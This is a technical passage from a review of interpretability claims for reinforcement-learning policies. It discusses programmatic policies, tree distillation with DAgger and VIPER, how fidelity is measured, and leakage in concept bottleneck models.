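But a hypothesis still needs a test, as the racing program shows. Verma and colleagues found that their programs finished laps on four unfamiliar tracks where their neural drivers crashed, and presented this as an advantage of programs. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They halved the reward for forward speed and trained new neural drivers. Of the 13 that learned to complete the easier training track, about 75 percent also completed one unfamiliar track and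 about 70 percent completed another. A network could therefore do well on new tracks if it drove cautiously, which nobody could have learned by reading the program.

Displaying a learned policy does not establish that typical runs produce equally readable ones. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 drivers to get those 13 successful ones, and a reader shown only one of the 13 would not have known about the other 17. They also note that the original results for both programs and networks came from only three models.

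Displaying the learned rules also does not show that anyone other than the authors understands the policy. The authors chose the variables, often designed the rule language, and have probably watched the agent run, so they can fill in gaps that would stop other readers.

### How small a rule needs no study

Some rules, such as "push right if the pole leans right", are arguably so simple that displaying them is enough, and no study is needed to show that people can follow them. But it is hard to say how simple a rule must be to qualify. Siu and colleagues note that researchers in formal logic sometimes require an interpretable formula not to be too large, without stating what counts as large.

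One reasonable limit is that a reader can list every case, and the action in each, without doing calculations or looking up anything missing from the page. The two-test pole policy passes because its thresholds divide the states into four cases, and it pushes right in one of them. The racing program has only one "if" and two sensors, but it fails because working out a single action takes six readings and several multiplications. The five GetOut rules fail because they do not determine what happens when two of them apply, even though each is easy to read alone.

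The limit is probably lower for harder questions. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, participants judged formulas correctly less than half the time, even though the formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols and would fit easily in a paper. Within that range, length had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied a formula would win a game, which is much harder than working out one action.

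Showing a learned rule that is small enough to read does not establish that its English description is correct or that readers would notice the rule's faults. The description can be wrong even for a policy with only two tests, as in *BASIL*.

### Cheap repairs

Researchers could fix much of this with little extra work by ranking their trained policies by reward and printing the median and the worst as well as the best. The necessary runs often already exist. For their 2019 paper, Verma and colleagues reported median lap times and crash rates over 25 random seeds, so they could have printed the program with the median lap time without further training. A policy with median reward might still be unusually simple, so a paper should also give the length of every policy. Bashir and colleagues avoided hand-picking in another way, by taking 20 programs at equal intervals from an ordered set of about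 1,000.

Researchers should also make the unpruned policy available, report scores for both versions, and state whether pruning changed any actions. If the removed tests were redundant, as in the trees that Silva and colleagues pruned, one sentence saying so is enough. NUDGE can also drop rules with low weights, which could change what the agent does, so researchers would need to compare the two versions over many states.

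To check the English description, researchers could deposit a dated copy before testing it. They would then draw states at random, ask someone who has read only the description to predict the policy's action in each, and count how often the predictions match the policy's actions. If the description were "Jump when the enemy is close" and the policy jumped in only 43 percent of the states where the enemy is close, the result would count against the description.

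Bashir and colleagues automated a similar test. They instruct one language model to describe a program in plain English without going through it line by line. Another tries to rebuild the program from the description, and the researchers compare how the two programs behave. They keep the best of five attempts, which makes the description look better than it is, and a language model may know more about a game than a human reader. The test could still catch some errors before publication, such as the missing direction of swing in Vos and Verwer's description of their pole policy.

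## Whether the policy shown is the policy that acts

The policy shown to readers can differ from the policy that controls the machine. Neural networks are usually easier to train than trees or programs, so researchers often train a network first and derive the readable policy from it. How much the difference matters depends on which policy they deploy.

### How distillation works

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to distil a complex policy, known as the expert, into a simpler one. Researchers run the expert, record each state and the action it takes there, and fit a decision tree to these pairs with an ordinary classification algorithm, using the actions as labels.

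Problems start when the tree, not the expert, controls the pole. If the expert keeps the pole within a degree or two of upright, the recordings contain almost no states in which the pole leans by eight degrees, so the tree's choices there are little better than guesses. One early mistake can lead to those states, where the tree makes more mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse the copy can perform than the expert. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the copy errs with probability ε on the expert's states, then over T steps the copy's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. Roughly, there are T chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. For cart-pole, with 500 steps and one error in a thousand, the bound is 500² × 0.001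 = 250, half the maximum score. This is a worst case, but the excess loss does grow quadratically on some problems.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects data in the states that the copy reaches:

1. The expert controls the agent, and researchers fit a first copy to the recorded states and actions.
2. The copy takes control. For each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action it would have taken, but the copy keeps control.
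3. Researchers add these labelled states to all the earlier data and fit a new copy.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 and keep the copy that does best on validation data.

If ε is the error rate on the states the copy itself visits, the bound becomes uTε, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover with a loss of two steps, the bound for cart-pole falls from 250 to 2 × 500 × 0.001 = 1. If the expert can't recover from some mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the bound can return to 250.

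DAgger also gives the copy more data, which might help regardless of where the data come from. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small network that imitated a scripted player of a shooting game. The network disagreed with the script in 22.7 percent of the states it reached. Retraining with DAgger cut this to 14.9 percent and improved the network's aim. Adding the same number of states from the script's games did not produce the same gain.

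DAgger treats all mistakes alike, although pushing the wrong way hardly matters when the pole is upright and still, and can end the run when it is already falling. VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, takes this into account by using the expert's estimates of future reward. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on, and let V(s) be the total if the expert chooses the first action too. VIPER gives each state the weight

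V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the cost of the worst possible choice. Suppose V is 400 in two states, and the worst action would reduce it to 399 in one and to 40 in the other. The weights are 1 and 360. VIPER samples its training examples in proportion to these weights, so if both states are equally common in the data, the tree-fitting algorithm sees the dangerous one 360 times as often. Otherwise, VIPER follows the same loop as DAgger.

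In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. VIPER's advantage may be smaller for trees that people can read. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, compared VIPER with a DAgger-style method using trees at most five tests deep. VIPER averaged 457 on cart-pole and −200 on lunar lander, while the DAgger-style method averaged 446 and −197.

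### Fidelity depends on the choice of states

Fidelity is how often a copy chooses the same action as the original:

fidelity = P(π_copy(s) = π_original(s)), with s drawn from d.

Here d is a distribution over states that determines how often each state comes up in the test. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) estimates fidelity as the share of matches in 20,000 held-out examples, for trees with about 1,800 tests each.

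A fidelity figure means little unless the paper also specifies d. Suppose a tree matches a pole-balancing network in 99.9 percent of states within five degrees of upright, but in only half of the states beyond that. The same two policies then have at least three fidelities:

| States in the test | Share beyond five degrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Those the network visits | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Those the tree visits | 20% | 89.9% |
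| Only those beyond five degrees | 100% | 50% |

Researchers can choose the distribution of states deliberately. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trained a tree only on states in which the load on at least one power line exceeded 0.85, just below the load of about 0.9 at which the controller intervenes. Measuring fidelity on such states would be more demanding than measuring it when the grid needs no intervention.

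The same project illustrates two other problems with interpreting fidelity. The original controller used a few actions most of the time, which makes a high score easier to get. If a controller chooses one action in 90 percent of the test states, a tree with no splits can reach 90 percent fidelity by always choosing that action. The controller also chose its actions partly at random. If it picks an action 70 percent of the time in some state, a tree with one fixed action per state can match it there at most 70 percent of the time.

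Fidelity can rank a worse copy above a better one. Bastani and colleagues describe a corridor in which the agent starts in the middle. With 99 cells on each side, the expert walks left to the next-to-last cell and steps down to collect a reward of 300. A copy that always goes left agrees with the expert in 99 of its 100 steps, but it misses the step down and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right agrees with the expert in only one step out of 100, but it collects a reward of slightly less than 300 at the right end.

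Weighting each disagreement by the reward it loses corrects the ranking. The loss from the copy's action in state s is V(s) − Q(s, π_copy(s)), the reward lost by taking that action and then following the expert. Bastani and colleagues prove that averaging this loss over the states the copy visits and multiplying by the number of steps gives exactly the difference in total reward between the expert and the copy. In the corridor, the copy that goes left loses all 300 points through its single disagreement.

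### Small disagreements over long runs

A copy with 99 percent fidelity can still be very likely to disagree with the original policy at least once in a long run. If the copy has an independent 1 percent chance of disagreeing at each step, the chance that it agrees throughout a run of 1,000 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of complete agreement, the disagreement rate would have to be about 0.07 percent per step.

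Disagreements between the policy shown and the policy that acts are unlikely to be independent, because one unusual state tends to lead to another. An average disagreement rate of 1 percent could come from 99 runs in which the two match completely and one in which they never match. Papers should therefore report the share of runs with no disagreement as well as the average rate.

Harm in rare states is also hard to detect by sampling. If one state in 10,000 is dangerous and the tree is wrong only in those states, its fidelity is still 99.99 percent. A random sample of 20,000 states would contain two dangerous ones on average, but would have a 14 percent chance of containing none. Even if a test on 20,000 independent states finds no disagreement, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 0.015 percent. At that rate, about one 1,000-step run in seven would include a disagreement.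 Consecutive states from the same run are not independent, so in practice the assurance is weaker.

### Deploying the tree or explaining the network

If researchers deploy the tree, its fidelity to the network doesn't matter, because the network was used only to train the tree. The tree's own performance matters instead. But if they deploy the network and publish the tree as an explanation of it, their claim depends entirely on how faithfully the tree matches the network.

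The tree that Bastani and colleagues trained for their toy version of Pong shows why it matters whether the policy shown is the policy that acts. The network and its 31-node tree both got the maximum score, averaged over 50 games, but a solver found a starting position from which the tree loses. The network did not lose from that position, though the researchers could not say whether it had other faults. They fixed the tree by adding a test at the top and proved that the repaired tree never loses. This proof is a good reason to install the tree, but it provides no assurance about the network.

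Two policies can also succeed equally often while behaving differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree distilled from a network that balances a pole with smoothly varying forces. On a shared set of recorded states, the tree's forces were close to the network's, and the tree succeeded in all 50 test runs of 1,000 steps. But when the tree was in control, it switched rapidly between a few fixed forces. It could replace the network if the motor can tolerate the switching, but it would mislead readers about how the network moves the cart. Exact matches are too strict a test for continuous forces, so any claim of agreement needs a stated tolerance.

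Requiring fidelity to an expert can make a tree worse at the task. In the four-cell grid built by Kohler, Akrour and Preux, a tree with one test can be optimal. Several actions are equally good in the goal cell, and an optimal expert that goes left there uses three actions across the grid. A one-test tree has only two leaves, so it can't reproduce all three, and imitating this expert often gave a worse tree. Imitation found the best tree more often when the expert, still optimal, broke ties at random.

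Topin and colleagues make the same point with a three-lane road. The first lane gives 10 percent less reward than the others, which have potholes. The best policy weaves between lanes to avoid the potholes, and a decision tree needs many tests to represent it. A shallow tree trained to imitate this policy drives into potholes, while one that learns directly from the reward can stay in the first lane.

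### What conversion can cost

Instead of distilling a network, Silva and colleagues trained smooth, or soft, trees, which are easier to adjust gradually than ordinary trees, and then converted them. For a state x, each test in a soft tree gives its "yes" branch the weight

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ))),

where β·x is a weighted sum of all the variables, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharp the boundary is. The "no" branch gets the remaining weight. To convert a test, the researchers divide the threshold by the weight of the one variable they keep, which is the most heavily weighted. Each leaf keeps only its preferred action.

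Converting a soft tree can change its action, as a made-up pole policy shows. The policy's only test is whether 0.7 × angle + 0.6 × angular velocity exceeds 0.1, with α = 10, and "yes" means push right. If the pole is upright but falling to the right at 0.5 radians per second, the sum is 0.3 and the soft tree pushes right with probability 0.88. Conversion keeps only the angle, so the test becomes "angle > 0.143", because 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.143. The converted tree therefore pushes left here, and keeps doing so until the pole leans about eight degrees to the right.

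Silva and colleagues report average rewards before and after conversion. Their rule lists are trees in which each test leads either to an action or to the next test.

| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft mini-game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Converted tree | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
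| Converted rule list | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Tree fitted to the best policy's actions | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

The loss varies widely between tasks, and the StarCraft rule list keeps only 6 percent of its score. In wildfire tracking, both converted policies still do much better than the network. The abstract's claim that the approach matches or beats a neural network on every task is true of the soft trees, but the converted trees fall well short of the network on lunar lander and StarCraft.

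The converted tree's near-perfect score on cart-pole may be unusual. When Marton and colleagues trained soft trees and converted them, the average score fell from 500 to 128. A likely reason for the difference is that Silva and colleagues converted the best agents from a range of tree sizes, whereas Marton and colleagues averaged over five training runs. The two groups also got very different cart-pole results from distillation, which trains a tree to imitate a network. Silva and colleagues' distilled trees scored 66.3, while Marton and colleagues' scored 446 or 476, depending on depth. A poor result for distillation may therefore reflect how carefully the researchers carried it out.

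### Training the readable policy directly

Marton and colleagues designed SYMPOL to avoid conversion. A SYMPOL policy chooses actions using an ordinary tree, in which each test has a definite answer. Such a tree is hard to train because a tiny change to a threshold usually changes no actions, so there is no gradient to follow. SYMPOL therefore calculates each update as if the answers varied smoothly. The policy itself remains an ordinary tree throughout training, so it doesn't need to be converted at the end.

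These are the average test rewards for five control tasks:

| Policy | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL tree | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Distilled tree, up to eight tests deep | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Converted soft tree | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

SYMPOL's trees are also smaller, averaging about 50 nodes after pruning, compared with 292 for the distilled trees. On lunar lander, however, all the trees score far below the network. The distilled tree scores −150, although the network it imitates scored 256 in validation. The SYMPOL tree scored only −9 in validation, which left much less room for a drop. Training a tree directly avoids the loss from conversion, but a small tree still performs badly on a task that doesn't suit it.

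Marton and colleagues call the drop in reward after conversion "information loss", and argue that it leaves readers unsure whether they are interpreting the actual policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) likewise describes a mismatch between the policy that training optimises and the one that people interpret. This mismatch is a serious problem if the network stays in control. If the converted tree takes over, readers are interpreting the policy that acts, but that policy earns less reward than the network did. Reward is also an imperfect measure of mismatch, since the distilled tree and the network score about the same on mountain car but could still choose different actions in many states.

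CUSTARD, the method of Topin and colleagues, makes building a decision tree part of the agent's task. At the start of each decision, the agent has only the full range of each variable. It can test whether, for example, x is at most 1, usually for a small penalty, and the result narrows the range. Once it takes an ordinary action, the ranges reset. If its choices depend only on these ranges, its tests and actions form a tree that represents the learned behaviour exactly.

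Kohler, Akrour and Preux show that this amounts to acting under partial observability, or choosing actions without seeing the full state. All four cells of their grid look the same to the agent when a decision begins. The value it learns for asking a question is therefore an average over cells it can't tell apart, and this average shifts as its behaviour changes. Memory would help, but a tree has none. Finding the best policy under these restrictions is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

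In the researchers' grid experiments, the most common result was a tree with no tests, which always takes the same action. To check that partial observability was the cause, they tried a task in which actions do not affect the next state, which removes the difficulty. Standard algorithms then consistently found the best tree.

They also tried to reproduce the results of Topin and colleagues, who had reported averages above 198 for CUSTARD on a version of cart-pole with a top score of 200. The best setup in the reproduction averaged 139, while a typical tree trained by imitation scored 185. The original paper omits some details, such as how the trees' depth was limited in this task, so differences in implementation could explain part of the gap.

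Some forms of direct training may still work despite these failures. SYMPOL fixes the tree's maximum shape in advance and learns only what goes in it. Kohler, Akrour and Preux recommend that researchers focus on trees of this kind or on imitation.

### Policies that keep a neural part

A neural network used only in training does not affect whether the printed policy matches the one in use. SYMPOL, for example, trains with a network that estimates future reward, but the tree alone chooses the actions. Other policies still need a network when they run.

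The readable part of a policy often takes its input from a neural network. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent interpretable methods for games assume access to a neural object extractor, which turns the screen image into a list of objects. The complete policy is then T(g(x)), where x is the image, g is the extractor and T is the readable part, so a paper that prints only T leaves out part of the policy.

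Even small errors in the hidden half of the policy can change its action. The two-test pole policy compares the angle with −0.02 radians, or about one degree to the left. A camera network that misjudges the angle by two degrees can change the result of this test whenever the pole is nearly upright, which is most of the time. Someone who measured the true angle and followed the printed tree would then often predict the wrong push.

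A network can also share control with a readable policy. For example, a controller might use a tree when the pole is within five degrees of upright and a network otherwise. The tree might make 99.5 percent of the decisions, but the network would make nearly all of those that could prevent a fall. A fairer way to describe the split is to weight each state as VIPER does, by how much reward the worst action would lose there. If that loss averages 1 point in the tree's states and 300 in the network's, the network controls 0.5 percent of the decisions but about 60 percent of the reward at stake.

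Delays can make an agent behave differently from its printed policy, even when the policy has no neural component. In a game that does not pause, the previous action continues until the next decision arrives. Shin and colleagues kept their scripted player's rules the same but made it wait for a reply from the network's server before each move. This reduced its shooting accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points on one computer but made almost no difference on another, which hardly ever missed a game step.

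### What a paper should report

A paper should specify which policy acts, including any neural parts and what they do. If a tree controls the system, researchers can log the states and actions as it runs, feed the states into the printed tree, and count how often its actions differ from the logged ones. For a tree with fixed actions, the count should be zero. Rounding can cause mismatches: if a stored threshold of −0.0187 is printed as −0.02, the deployed and printed trees give different actions for some angles between those values. Researchers can avoid this by deploying the rounded tree.

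For a deployed tree, the paper should report the tree's own average and worst rewards over several training runs, next to those of the policy it came from. Reporting the tree's fidelity to that policy is optional.

Fidelity is essential for a tree that explains a deployed network. The main test should use states that the network encounters in deployment, because people will rely on the explanation there. A separate test should cover states where a wrong action would have serious consequences, including rare ones that researchers must create deliberately. The researchers should also report how often a tree with no splits, which always chooses the same action, would match the network, and list the disagreements with the most serious consequences.

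For the pole, such a report could be as short as this, with invented numbers: "The network controls the cart. The tree chose the same action as the network in 99.7 percent of 100,000 states from 200 of the network's runs, compared with 52 percent for always pushing left. In the 1,000 states with the most at stake, the tree matched the network 81 percent of the time. It matched at every step in 62 of the 200 runs." An engineer could tell from this that the tree predicts the network's actions well during ordinary balancing but poorly when the pole is about to fall.

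## Whether the named concepts mean what they say

A printed policy can match the deployed one exactly and still mislead readers, because a term such as "enemy near" may not track what its name describes. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then credited the programs with understanding. He suggested calling such a procedure "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something.

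If a policy's rule reads "if u7 > 0.5, jump" instead of "if enemy_near > 0.5, jump", the name no longer helps, and a reader needs evidence that u7 is high when an enemy is near and low otherwise. A concept bottleneck provides some of that evidence, because researchers usually train each unit to match labels for the concept it is named after. But a unit can match its labels perfectly and still carry unrelated information.

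### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck, a concept predictor g turns an input, such as a camera image, into concept values, and a decision part f turns those values into a label or an action. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, write the resulting policy as π(s) = f(g(s)), where s is the input. Their image-based version of cart-pole has four concepts, the usual positions and speeds of the cart and pole.

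A concept's value can be hard, meaning 0 or 1, or soft, meaning any number in between. A soft value of 0.9 for "enemy near" is supposed to mean a 90 percent chance that an enemy is near.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, set out three training modes. In the table, c stands for the true concept values and y for the correct label, while L_c and L_y are the errors in the concepts and in the final output:

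| Mode | What the concept predictor g minimises | What the decision part f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | λ L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y) | The same sum |

Independent training fits f on true concept values only, so f can't learn to exploit anything else in g's predictions. Sequential training fits f on the values that g actually produces, including their quirks. Joint training also adjusts g to improve f's predictions. λ sets the weight on concept accuracy, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network whose training does nothing to make its units match their names.

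Reinforcement learning usually provides no correct action to use as y, so a reward-based loss replaces L_y. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives the joint version as L_RL + λL_C. Under this objective, g lowers its loss by storing in the concept values anything that helps the agent earn reward. Ye and colleagues avoid some of this pressure by doing sequential training in rounds. In each round, they train g on labelled states, freeze it, and then train f on reward.

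### How a correct concept can carry extra information

Imagine a shooting game in which the agent should explore when no enemy is near. When one is near, it should shoot if it has ammunition and retreat if it doesn't. The designers have provided a single concept, "enemy near", and joint training produces these values:

| Situation | Learned value of "enemy near" | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| No enemy near | 0.03 | Explore |
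| Enemy near, no ammunition | 0.91 | Retreat |
| Enemy near, ammunition left | 0.97 | Shoot |

A decision tree trained on this concept could then be:

```
enemy near > 0.50 ?
├─ no:   explore
└─ yes:  enemy near > 0.94 ?
         ├─ no:   retreat
         └─ yes:  shoot
```

The agent always acts correctly, and the concept is also correct, since its value exceeds 0.5 exactly when an enemy is near. But the split at 0.94 tests for ammunition, which isn't named anywhere in the tree. A reader would wrongly conclude that the agent shoots when it is more certain an enemy is near, and might expect it to retreat from an enemy half hidden in fog.

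Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is its learned value and Y is the task label, here the best action. Suppose an enemy is near half the time, and the agent has ammunition in half of those cases. The best action then has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Knowing whether an enemy is near removes 1 bit, and knowing the learned value removes all 1.5, so half a bit has leaked. A concept can also leak information about another concept, if its learned value reveals more about that concept than its true value would.

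Espinosa Zarlenga summarises two works from 2021 that drew attention to the problem. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction, to show that an accurate concept predictor may rely on features unrelated to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft values can let the decision part use information about other concepts or about the task.

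Rounding each value to 0 or 1 would erase the difference between 0.91 and 0.97. Parisini and colleagues say that models with hard values and independent training cannot leak. However, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even with hard values, though it was weaker. Both statements could be true if the training modes differed. For example, a predictor might wrongly output 0 for "enemy near" whenever ammunition is low. A decision part trained on those outputs could learn to use the pattern, but one trained on the true concepts could not.

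Missing concepts are a common cause of leakage. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) classified pictures of clothing using eight concepts such as "tops", which cannot separate a T-shirt from a pullover. A linear classifier given the true concepts was 60 percent accurate, but a standard concept bottleneck reached 91 percent. Its accuracy fell to about 60 percent when the researchers replaced its concept values with the true ones. When they allowed each type of clothing to depend only on the concepts relevant to it, accuracy was 57 percent.

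A decision part that is too simple for the task can also cause leakage. When Parisini and colleagues used a linear decision part for nonlinear tasks, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. Researchers make policies readable by using a short tree or a linear formula, but training may then move the complexity into the concept values, where people can't see it.

### Measuring leakage

For each concept i, Parisini and colleagues compute a concepts-task leakage score:

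CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)) / H(y)).

H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label, so the score for "enemy near" would be (1.5 − 1) / 1.5, or about 0.33. Mutual information is estimated from the distances between neighbouring data points, and the score is averaged over all concepts. A companion score compares pairs of concepts in the same way.

Their results show why concept accuracy alone is poor evidence. Two models trained on a dataset of three-dimensional shapes both had 100 percent accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept value with the true one, one model kept its perfect task accuracy and the other fell to about 33 percent. The leakage scores correctly flagged the second model. Across eight datasets, some of them variants of one another, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost after this replacement ranged from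 0.49 to 0.84. It was weakest on photographs of skin lesions, one of only two real-world datasets in the comparison.

Makonnen and colleagues measure a slightly different quantity, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information the learned concepts add about the task once the true concepts are known. They train one classifier to predict y from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and learned concepts together. The estimated leakage is the improvement in average log loss, a standard penalty for uncertain or wrong predictions. In the shooting game, a classifier given only the fact that an enemy is near cannot predict whether the action is to shoot or retreat. Adding the learned value determines which it is, and the loss falls by half a bit on average.

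The two measures can disagree. Suppose the unit named "enemy near" tracked only ammunition, which the agent has half the time whether or not an enemy is near. This unit would carry 0.5 bits about the best action, less than the 1 bit in the true concept, so its CTL score would be 0, but the conditional measure would be 0.5 bits. Parisini and colleagues treat such cases as poor concept learning rather than leakage, and an accuracy check would catch a concept this inaccurate. A slightly inaccurate and slightly leaky concept would be harder to catch, because the information lost through inaccuracy can offset the information gained through leakage.

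Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure mainly on synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage. The estimates generally fell with the true amount, but they varied with the choice of classifier, and a few were negative, although leakage cannot be. For a real model, an estimate near zero could therefore mean either that the concepts leak little or no information or that the classifier failed to detect the leakage.

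Applying either measure to a policy requires a substitute for the correct label, and the policy's own action is a natural choice. If the policy always takes the same action given the same predicted concept values ĉ, then I(action; ĉ | c) is the uncertainty about its action that remains for someone who knows the true value c of every concept. This uncertainty includes the effect of ordinary concept errors as well as leakage, but both would mislead a reader who looks at the game and then applies the printed rules.

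### Setting a concept by hand

In an intervention test, researchers overwrite a concept's value and check whether the output changes as it should. Correcting a wrong value should usually improve the output. For soft concepts, researchers commonly set the value to the 5th or 95th percentile of the unit's values instead of 0 or 1.

Leakage can make a correct intervention harmful. Suppose the agent in the shooting game has no ammunition and meets an enemy, so "enemy near" is 0.91 and the agent is about to retreat. An engineer confirms that an enemy is near and sets the value to 0.97, the 95th percentile. The agent now tries to fire an empty gun, because the intervention changed a concept value that was already right and overwrote the information about ammunition it contained. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports this effect in standard concept bottlenecks,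 whose error could rise as researchers set more concepts to their true values.

Deliberately setting a concept to a wrong value also helps test whether the policy uses it. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to both corrections and corruptions of their values. If an agent still shoots at enemies after someone sets "enemy near" to 0, it must be getting the information some other way.

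Parisini and colleagues conclude that a poor result on these tests reliably indicates leakage, but a good result does not reliably rule it out. For example, an agent might have a clean unit for "enemy near" but carry information about ammunition in another unit, which the engineer never changes. Switching "enemy near" on and off would then have exactly the expected effect despite the leakage.

The kind of error researchers introduce also matters. Ye and colleagues added random noise to their policies' concept values, then restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the most helpful, and the reward recovered. For cart-pole, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 11 degrees for the pole's angle if they measured it in radians. The recovery shows that the decision part makes sensible use of true values. It is weaker evidence about leakage, because leakage is not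 random noise but a systematic pattern that the decision part may have learned to use.

Interventions are better at showing that a concept matters than at showing what it means. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent whose concepts have numbers instead of names. When the researchers replaced the moves chosen under concept C16 with random legal ones, the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100 to 51.8 percent, although C16 was active in only 15.4 percent of states. C16 is clearly important, but the result would fit the name "corner defence" as well as "capture threat".

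*Escaping Local Views* (2026) describes agents that learn concepts without labels. The researchers later named each concept after its dominant input feature, then forced concepts on or off during battles. Some of these changes reduced the win rate much more than others, though each setting had only ten runs. This is evidence that the agents use the concepts, but it does not confirm the names, which leave out whatever else the concepts represent.

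Researchers can test a concept's meaning more directly in a simulator. They can take a state in which an enemy is near, change only the ammunition, and see whether the value of "enemy near" changes. If it goes from 0.91 to 0.97, the value also depends on ammunition, so the name is incomplete. They can repeat this for every variable in the simulator, so they don't have to guess in advance which ones might have leaked into the concept.

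### The case for tolerating leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Designers rarely think of every concept a task requires. If the designers of the shooting game forgot to include ammunition as a concept, an agent without leakage can't tell when to shoot and performs badly.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the extra information supplies what the task needs and the named concepts lack. Localisation means that the information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that an intervention changes. In the game, one unit would represent only whether an enemy is near, and something separate would represent ammunition, so an engineer could correct the enemy unit without damaging the information about ammunition.

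To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty equal to the task error when every named concept has its true value. The model then learns to use true concept values when it receives them and to rely on its other units for the rest. The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species and kept only 22 of the dataset's 112 concepts. It compared a model that had units for the 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed units with a model that had only the 22 named units and used independent training.

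| Measure | 22 named units | 22 named and 500 unnamed units |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept score | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Top five weights shared with the named-only model | 4.45 (a second training run) | 4.31 |

The concept score is the chance that the model gives a higher value to a random picture with the concept than to one without it. The last row relies on both decision parts being linear. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights and counted how many the two models shared. They shared almost as many as two training runs of the named-only model did. Without the penalty, they shared only 2.01 of the five.

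The larger model also improved more reliably under interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the usual measures give no reason to call it less interpretable, and that critics who say leakage destroys interpretability need to define interpretability so that evidence could refute their claim. On this view, partial explanations are still useful, and human experts often give them too.

These experiments show that leakage doesn't always make a model unresponsive to interventions. For identifying birds, the larger model is probably also the better choice, because an extra 26 percentage points of accuracy matter more than a complete account of each mistake.

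### What 500 unnamed units can hide

None of these measures describes what the 500 unnamed units do. The concept score covers only the 22 named units, and interventions change only those. The weight comparison includes the unnamed units, but ranking individual weights does not show their combined influence. Suppose a species has five named units with a weight of 2 each and 500 unnamed units with a weight of 0.1 each. If every unit has the value 1, the named units contribute 10 to the species' score and the unnamed ones 50, yet the top five weights would be the same as in a model with no unnamed units. A weight's size is also a poor guide to influence because the unnamed units have no fixed range, so a small weight can multiply a large value.

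The unnamed units seem to contribute a great deal to accuracy. After enough interventions, the larger model was more accurate than the named-only model was when given all 22 true concepts, so more accurate concepts cannot explain the whole difference.

In reply to a related objection, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that missing concepts limit every concept-based model, because even one without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems wrong for a model whose output depends only on the concept values it displays, since those values and the decision part explain the output completely, even when it is mistaken. For example, a reader could see that the model confuses two birds because none of its 22 concepts separates them. In the larger model, two birds with identical concept values can receive different labels for no visible reason. The leaky model is therefore less interpretable in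 a testable sense. People who see only the concept values and the weights on them should be worse at predicting its output.

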